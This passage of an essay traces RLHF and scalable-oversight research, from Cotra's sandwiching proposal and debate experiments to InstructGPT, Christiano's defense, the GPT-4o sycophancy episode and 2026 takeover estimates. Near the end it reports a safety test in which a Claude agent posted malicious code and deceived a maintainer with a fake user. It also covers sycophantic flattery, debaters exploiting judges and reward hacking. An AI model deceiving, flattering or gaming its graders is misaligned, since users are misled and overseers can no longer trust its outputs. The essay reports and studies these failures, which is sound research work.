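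Cotra agreed that approval could diverge from quality, but thought that attempts at sandwiching might produce the missing concepts. She said that little effort had gone into the problem and nobody knew whether it was easy or hard. Wentworth thought people had centuries of evidence on that question. He argued that a business owner who knows what they want but not the law, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not the business, usually ends up with a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do just as well. No business would pay for that, he said, but a large team of AI assistants might be able to do the equivalent by splitting the work into small pieces.

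So they disagreed mostly about whether hard judgments can be broken into easy ones, which people can test. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, raised a problem that such tests wouldn't settle. On moral questions, crowd workers and experts may disagree without either being mistaken, and then it isn't clear why one group should reproduce the other's answers.

### Yudkowsky and Hubinger on the draft

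Yudkowsky was friendlier to the proposal than Cotra had expected. Yudkowsky worried most that GPT-3 plainly contained medical knowledge and nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it. Training on human feedback pushes on the model from outside. Yudkowsky had more hope for methods that would find the knowledge inside, and thought a call for proposals should leave room for them. Yudkowsky said the summarization paper "didn't poke at the internals" but had at least found a more efficient way to push. If a proposal in this area had looked as good as that paper and Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it, Yudkowsky would have looked for other funders, possibly including MIRI. Cotra rewrote parts of the draft to sound less committed to one approach.

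Hubinger worried about wasted effort, because making GPT-3 give truly useful medical advice would take a lot of engineering that only applies to medicine. Hubinger suggested asking researchers to make GPT-3 answer honestly instead. Cotra feared that this would lead them to fix errors people could already spot and miss the cases where the model knows more than people do. Hubinger found this fairly convincing. They also found they both had the summarization paper in mind as the right sort of project. Cotra noted that OpenAI had skipped things a real product would need, such as examples from expert writers, and had still made the model noticeably more helpful.

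### What researchers tried next

OpenAI tried breaking up the task later in 2021, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The model summarizes short sections of a book, then summarizes the summaries, and repeats this until it has one summary of the whole book. Labelers can judge each step from a short passage, without reading the book. However, the model can leave out a detail that seems unimportant in its own section but matters two hundred pages later.

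For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries. The critiques helped people find more flaws, though the models sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own writing was also harder to criticize, so it isn't obvious that critics keep up. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) objects that a critic draws attention only to a summary's flaws, and suggests pairing it with a second model that argues for the summary's merits.

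*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reported the first experiment designed around sandwiching. Participants without the relevant knowledge answered hard questions by chatting with an unreliable language model. They did better than they had without it, and better than the model alone. That is encouraging, but Cotra had set the harder goal of matching the experts. The participants also consulted a fixed model rather than training one. Two later studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) were less encouraging. They gave people the output of an AI that was right most of the time, and the oversight methods they tested had no overall advantage over that.

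*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) came close to Cotra's coding example. It tried to help non-experts produce professional specifications for websites. Its system splits the job into a tree of small decisions and asks the user simple multiple-choice or ranking questions about each, allowing "don't know" as an answer. Specifications that GPT-5 wrote this way met 67% of the requirements the user was supposed to have in mind, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. The main results cover 37 websites and use another AI model to play the user, so they are weaker evidence about real people. The system also addresses only half of Wentworth's contract problem, because it helps users work out what they want but leaves them to judge whether they got it.

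#### Weak AI judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker model give accurate rewards to a stronger one. The stronger model solves a programming or logic problem and argues for its answer. A critic, the same strong model in a different role, says whether it agrees and why. The weaker model then judges the answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers check that judgment against tests or a known solution. For comparison, they ran the same procedure without the critic.

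They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Stronger model → judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% → 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% → 13% | +14.0 |
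| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% → 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% → 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% → 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where the critic helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. This bears on Wentworth's objection, because feedback training goes wrong when judges approve wrong answers that look good. A larger gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge didn't guarantee a benefit. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit over a single critique. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule, and that the result may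 not carry over to the fuzzy tasks Cotra cared about, where no test can check the answer.

#### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. By design, about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

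Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. In a comparison group, participants questioned a single model that argued for one answer, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This setup is meant to resemble ordinary feedback training. Combining several judges' votes by weight gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The improvement is real, but the final accuracy is low, since guessing gives 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Ninety-two people flipping coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The comparison may also be unfair to the single model, because the researchers told it which answer to defend, and in half the runs that answer was false. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting their models argue for their own answers.

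Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be chance. The difference between human and AI judges may be due less to being human than to how much the judge already knew. Both models were right about 85% of the time before reading the debate, so it had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it.

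Neither study trained a model on its judges' decisions, the step where overoptimization would appear. Carro and colleagues describe two other 2026 projects that did train models through debate. Kenton and colleagues found that, compared with standard training on AI feedback, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what its designers want. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge and got better answers to math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

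## From summaries to InstructGPT, and the team lead's later judgement

By the time Cotra's post came out, part of the summarization team had moved on to a product. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, but the model had only learned to continue text, so customers had to coax it into doing what they wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the 2020 method to this problem and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Paul Christiano, four of its twenty authors, had also written the summarization paper. Christiano had since left OpenAI.

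### What InstructGPT kept and what it changed

InstructGPT's training has the same stages as in 2020: imitation, then a reward model, then PPO with a KL penalty. Most of the changes follow from training the model to handle almost anything a customer might type, instead of only summarization.

| | Summarization (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Reddit posts | Mostly customers' prompts, some by labelers |
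| Examples to imitate | Posters' own TL;DRs | Labelers' answers to about 13,000 prompts |
| Preference data | 64,832 pairs | Rankings of 4 to 9 outputs for about 33,000 prompts |
| Largest policy | 6.7B | 175B |
| Reward model | Same size as the policy | 6B for every policy |
| Labelers | About 80 | About 40 |

The customers' prompts came from people using OpenAI's web interface to try an earlier version of InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations. The team took at most 200 prompts per user and tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Only 4.2% of the prompts used for the reward model were for summarization. Nearly half were requests to write something new, such as a story.

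A labeler who ranks K outputs compares K(K−1)/2 pairs at once, which is 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. Over 33,000 prompts, that gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, though pairs from one ranking overlap and so carry less information than separate ones. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, because each output could appear in as many as eight different updates. Putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update prevented the overfitting. It also reduced computation, because the reward model had to process each output only once.

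The other technical change dealt with lost abilities. After RLHF, the models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax", and worried that a high tax would tempt developers to use more capable but less aligned models. They added a second term to the training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(z)\big]$$

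The first term is the 2020 reward, including the KL penalty, averaged over prompts and outputs. In the second term, z is a piece of text from the pretraining data, and γ sets the term's weight. This term rewards the policy for giving high probability to ordinary text, as pretraining did. Adding it reduced the drop in performance on every test and put the model ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

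A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining term. It lowered the reward a lot, and the reading scores never fully recovered. This is likely because the penalty only measures how the policy has changed on customers' prompts, while the pretraining term covers all kinds of text.

### The results and the doubts from 2020

Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the original 175B GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when its prompt began with well-chosen examples, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should only use information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took less than 2% of the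 computation used to train GPT-3.

InstructGPT produced toxic text about 25% less often than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, about as often without that instruction, and much more often when instructed to be toxic. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on the two tests the team used.

The 2020 paper didn't include a model trained on good demonstrations that people were paid to write. The InstructGPT paper fills much of that gap. About 73% of the time, labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to a model of the same size that had only been trained to imitate labelers' own answers. But InstructGPT still had a larger labeling budget, because it started from that imitation model and was then trained using labelers' rankings as well. The paper doesn't test what would have happened if labelers had spent the ranking hours writing more demonstrations.

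The team also tested whether its models pleased only the people who had trained them. A separate group of labelers, who had contributed no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. The researchers also split the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, so the models had not just learned the quirks of a few individuals.

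This is better than anything in the 2020 paper, but the new labelers came from the same vendors. The customers who wrote the prompts also did not judge the answers, so labelers had to guess what a customer had meant.

Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the instructions to labelers. When the 175B model was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, followed by a list of possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers rewarded hedging because the researchers had told them to reward humility about uncertain facts, and that the reward model then learned to score hedging highly in general.

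### Whose preferences?

Stiennon and colleagues could define a good summary as one they liked, because people mostly agree about summaries. They warned that this would not carry over to tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. For those tasks, they thought it was probably inappropriate to treat researchers' labels as the gold standard, and they wanted people affected by the technology to help define good behavior and work as labelers.

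InstructGPT was such a task, and OpenAI followed the warning only in part. It chose labelers partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups, but also partly for their agreement with the researchers, who wrote the labeling instructions and settled edge cases in a chat room.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the InstructGPT models follow the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and that OpenAI's instructions shaped those preferences. OpenAI's customers also influenced the models through their prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI picked those customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees' contacts. The researchers say they are not claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They had shown that the method could fit a model to a particular group,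 and they thought no single model could satisfy everyone.

They suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, but note that somebody would still have to decide which groups count. They also suggest giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text affects that group most. Their own data could not support much of this because, to save money, they had most comparisons labeled by just one contractor each, so they usually couldn't tell where labelers disagreed.

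When two labelers did see the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time, much as in 2020, but the figure means something different here. Researchers comparing summaries had resolved most of their disagreements by talking, which suggests that many were oversights. On a prompt about a controversial topic, two careful people may still disagree after a long discussion, and a reward model trained on both people's labels will learn some mixture of their views.

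### Christiano's defense of the work

InstructGPT made the summarization research commercially useful, which raised the question of whether safety researchers should have done it. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

His reasons go back to 2015. He expected that the simplest workable way to align an AI system would be to have people, perhaps helped by other AI systems, rate its actions by their likely results, and then train it toward the actions they rated highly. He also expected problems with this approach, because people often can't tell what an action will lead to, and a system planning a treacherous turn could give its trainers little warning and do its damage before anyone could respond.

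Few machine learning researchers cared about these problems in 2017, because most of those Christiano spoke to thought human judgments cost too much to train on. The more ambitious methods he hoped would address the problems also depend on learning from a limited supply of human judgments, so he set out to get the basic version working.

The work took longer than Christiano had planned. In 2017 he and Alec Radford tried the method on language models that used an older type of neural network, but the results didn't look good enough to expand the project. Geoffrey Irving built the larger team that produced the 2019 paper, and Christiano took over the team when Irving went to DeepMind. The 2020 project brought the method close to something OpenAI could use in a product, and Lowe led the effort to turn it into one.

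Christiano's case for the work is mostly practical. Warnings that RLHF will eventually fail in some unfamiliar way persuade few people if nobody has built it, and a working system lets researchers find out which warnings are right. Debate and similar proposals also need the same machinery. The InstructGPT paper, which Lowe co-led, makes a similar argument. Lowe and his colleagues accept that current models don't pose the problems specific to superhuman ones, but think working on them is worthwhile because it gives constant feedback on what works.

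Critics had also argued that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to avoid behavior that looks bad. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without it. He added that they can deliberately train a model with a weak judge and use a stronger judge to find the bad behavior the weak one missed, so RLHF makes realistic failures easier to produce. He conceded that people who considered the whole approach hopeless would have a strong objection if they were right, but he thought their arguments mostly concerned systems well beyond human level. He thought it was still an open question whether models would deceive their trainers despite simple precautions.

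He did not treat progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. A more useful chatbot isn't by itself evidence of safety or danger. He wanted researchers to show that their work addressed a failure that matters, such as a model that gives a wrong answer despite having the knowledge to give the right one, or a model whose work is too hard for people to check. Cotra described the second failure in 2021.

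### Did RLHF start a race?

OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two months before Christiano's post, and the comments were mainly about ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

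Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. In his view, it became popular because it was a chat assistant that anyone could use, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second had been trained with PPO, and he had seen comparisons in which it was just modestly better.

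That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Another commenter pointed out that text-davinci-002 had also learned from human feedback, because OpenAI had trained it on outputs that people had rated highly. The two models differ in whether they were trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and possibly in other ways. The InstructGPT result, a 73% preference over a model trained on demonstrations, is a cleaner comparison and slightly supports Habryka's view. But it can't show how many people would have signed up for the weaker version.

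A few weeks later, Habryka offered Microsoft's new Bing chatbot as a natural experiment. It behaved far worse with the public than ChatGPT, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just done a poor job, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not. A third suggested that RLHF mainly prevents bad answers and does little to improve good ones. If so, a company worried about its reputation could need RLHF even if it barely changes average scores.

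The two moved closer once they put numbers on the disagreement. Habryka counted $200–500 billion of AI investment a year, so another $10 billion would increase it by 2–5%, which Christiano accepted. Christiano guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated closer to 8–16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building powerful general systems. He also worried that having more companies in the race would make AI harder to regulate. Both estimates are guesses about ChatGPT as a whole. In a footnote added later, Christiano estimated the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at a matter of days.

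Christiano himself raised the more damaging point against the original plan. He had expected debate, and methods that break a task into parts, to start giving interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He wrote that researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on ideas that suited smaller models. Cotra had credited him with bringing this research forward by about a year, but that mattered less if the next steps had to wait for bigger models.

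### When users' approval misled OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It calls this an early assessment and says each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

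Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, though none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and user test. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later.

Labelers could see that the overoptimized summaries of 2020 were bad, whereas users approved of GPT-4o's sycophantic answers. More thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or a more accurate reward model would not have helped, because the ratings recorded how users felt about an answer at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

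The InstructGPT paper had anticipated part of this when it noted that what a customer wants from a model, such as keeping people on a platform for longer, may not be what the model's users want. ChatGPT's users were now rating the answers themselves, without a customer in between, but people can also give a good rating to an answer that is bad for them. OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. The question of whose preferences to follow also involved more people now. OpenAI wrote that no single default could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week.

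### Christiano in 2026

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A recording of the first is available as the AI Safety Foundation's *AI alignment* (2026). Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

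Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton and Christiano described RLHF as a temporary fix. RLHF gives a model an incentive to score well on a task rather than teaching it to help people, and more complex systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano cited a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project and then used a fake user to persuade its maintainer that the code was reasonable.

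The test is good evidence that a model will deceive a person who is preventing it from reaching its goal. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because it doesn't show which part of Claude's training produced the behavior. Labs now also train models on tasks that a program can grade, and a model could learn from those tasks to treat people as obstacles without any labeler approving of it.

The same month, Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke as a private citizen to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

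This partly continues Christiano's earlier view. In 2023 he already expected RLHF to struggle with systems far more capable than people, and valued it as a way to study the problem while there was time. But he thought researchers could put off the deepest problems for a long while. By 2026 he thought there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and his main hope was that AI systems would work out a solution along the way.
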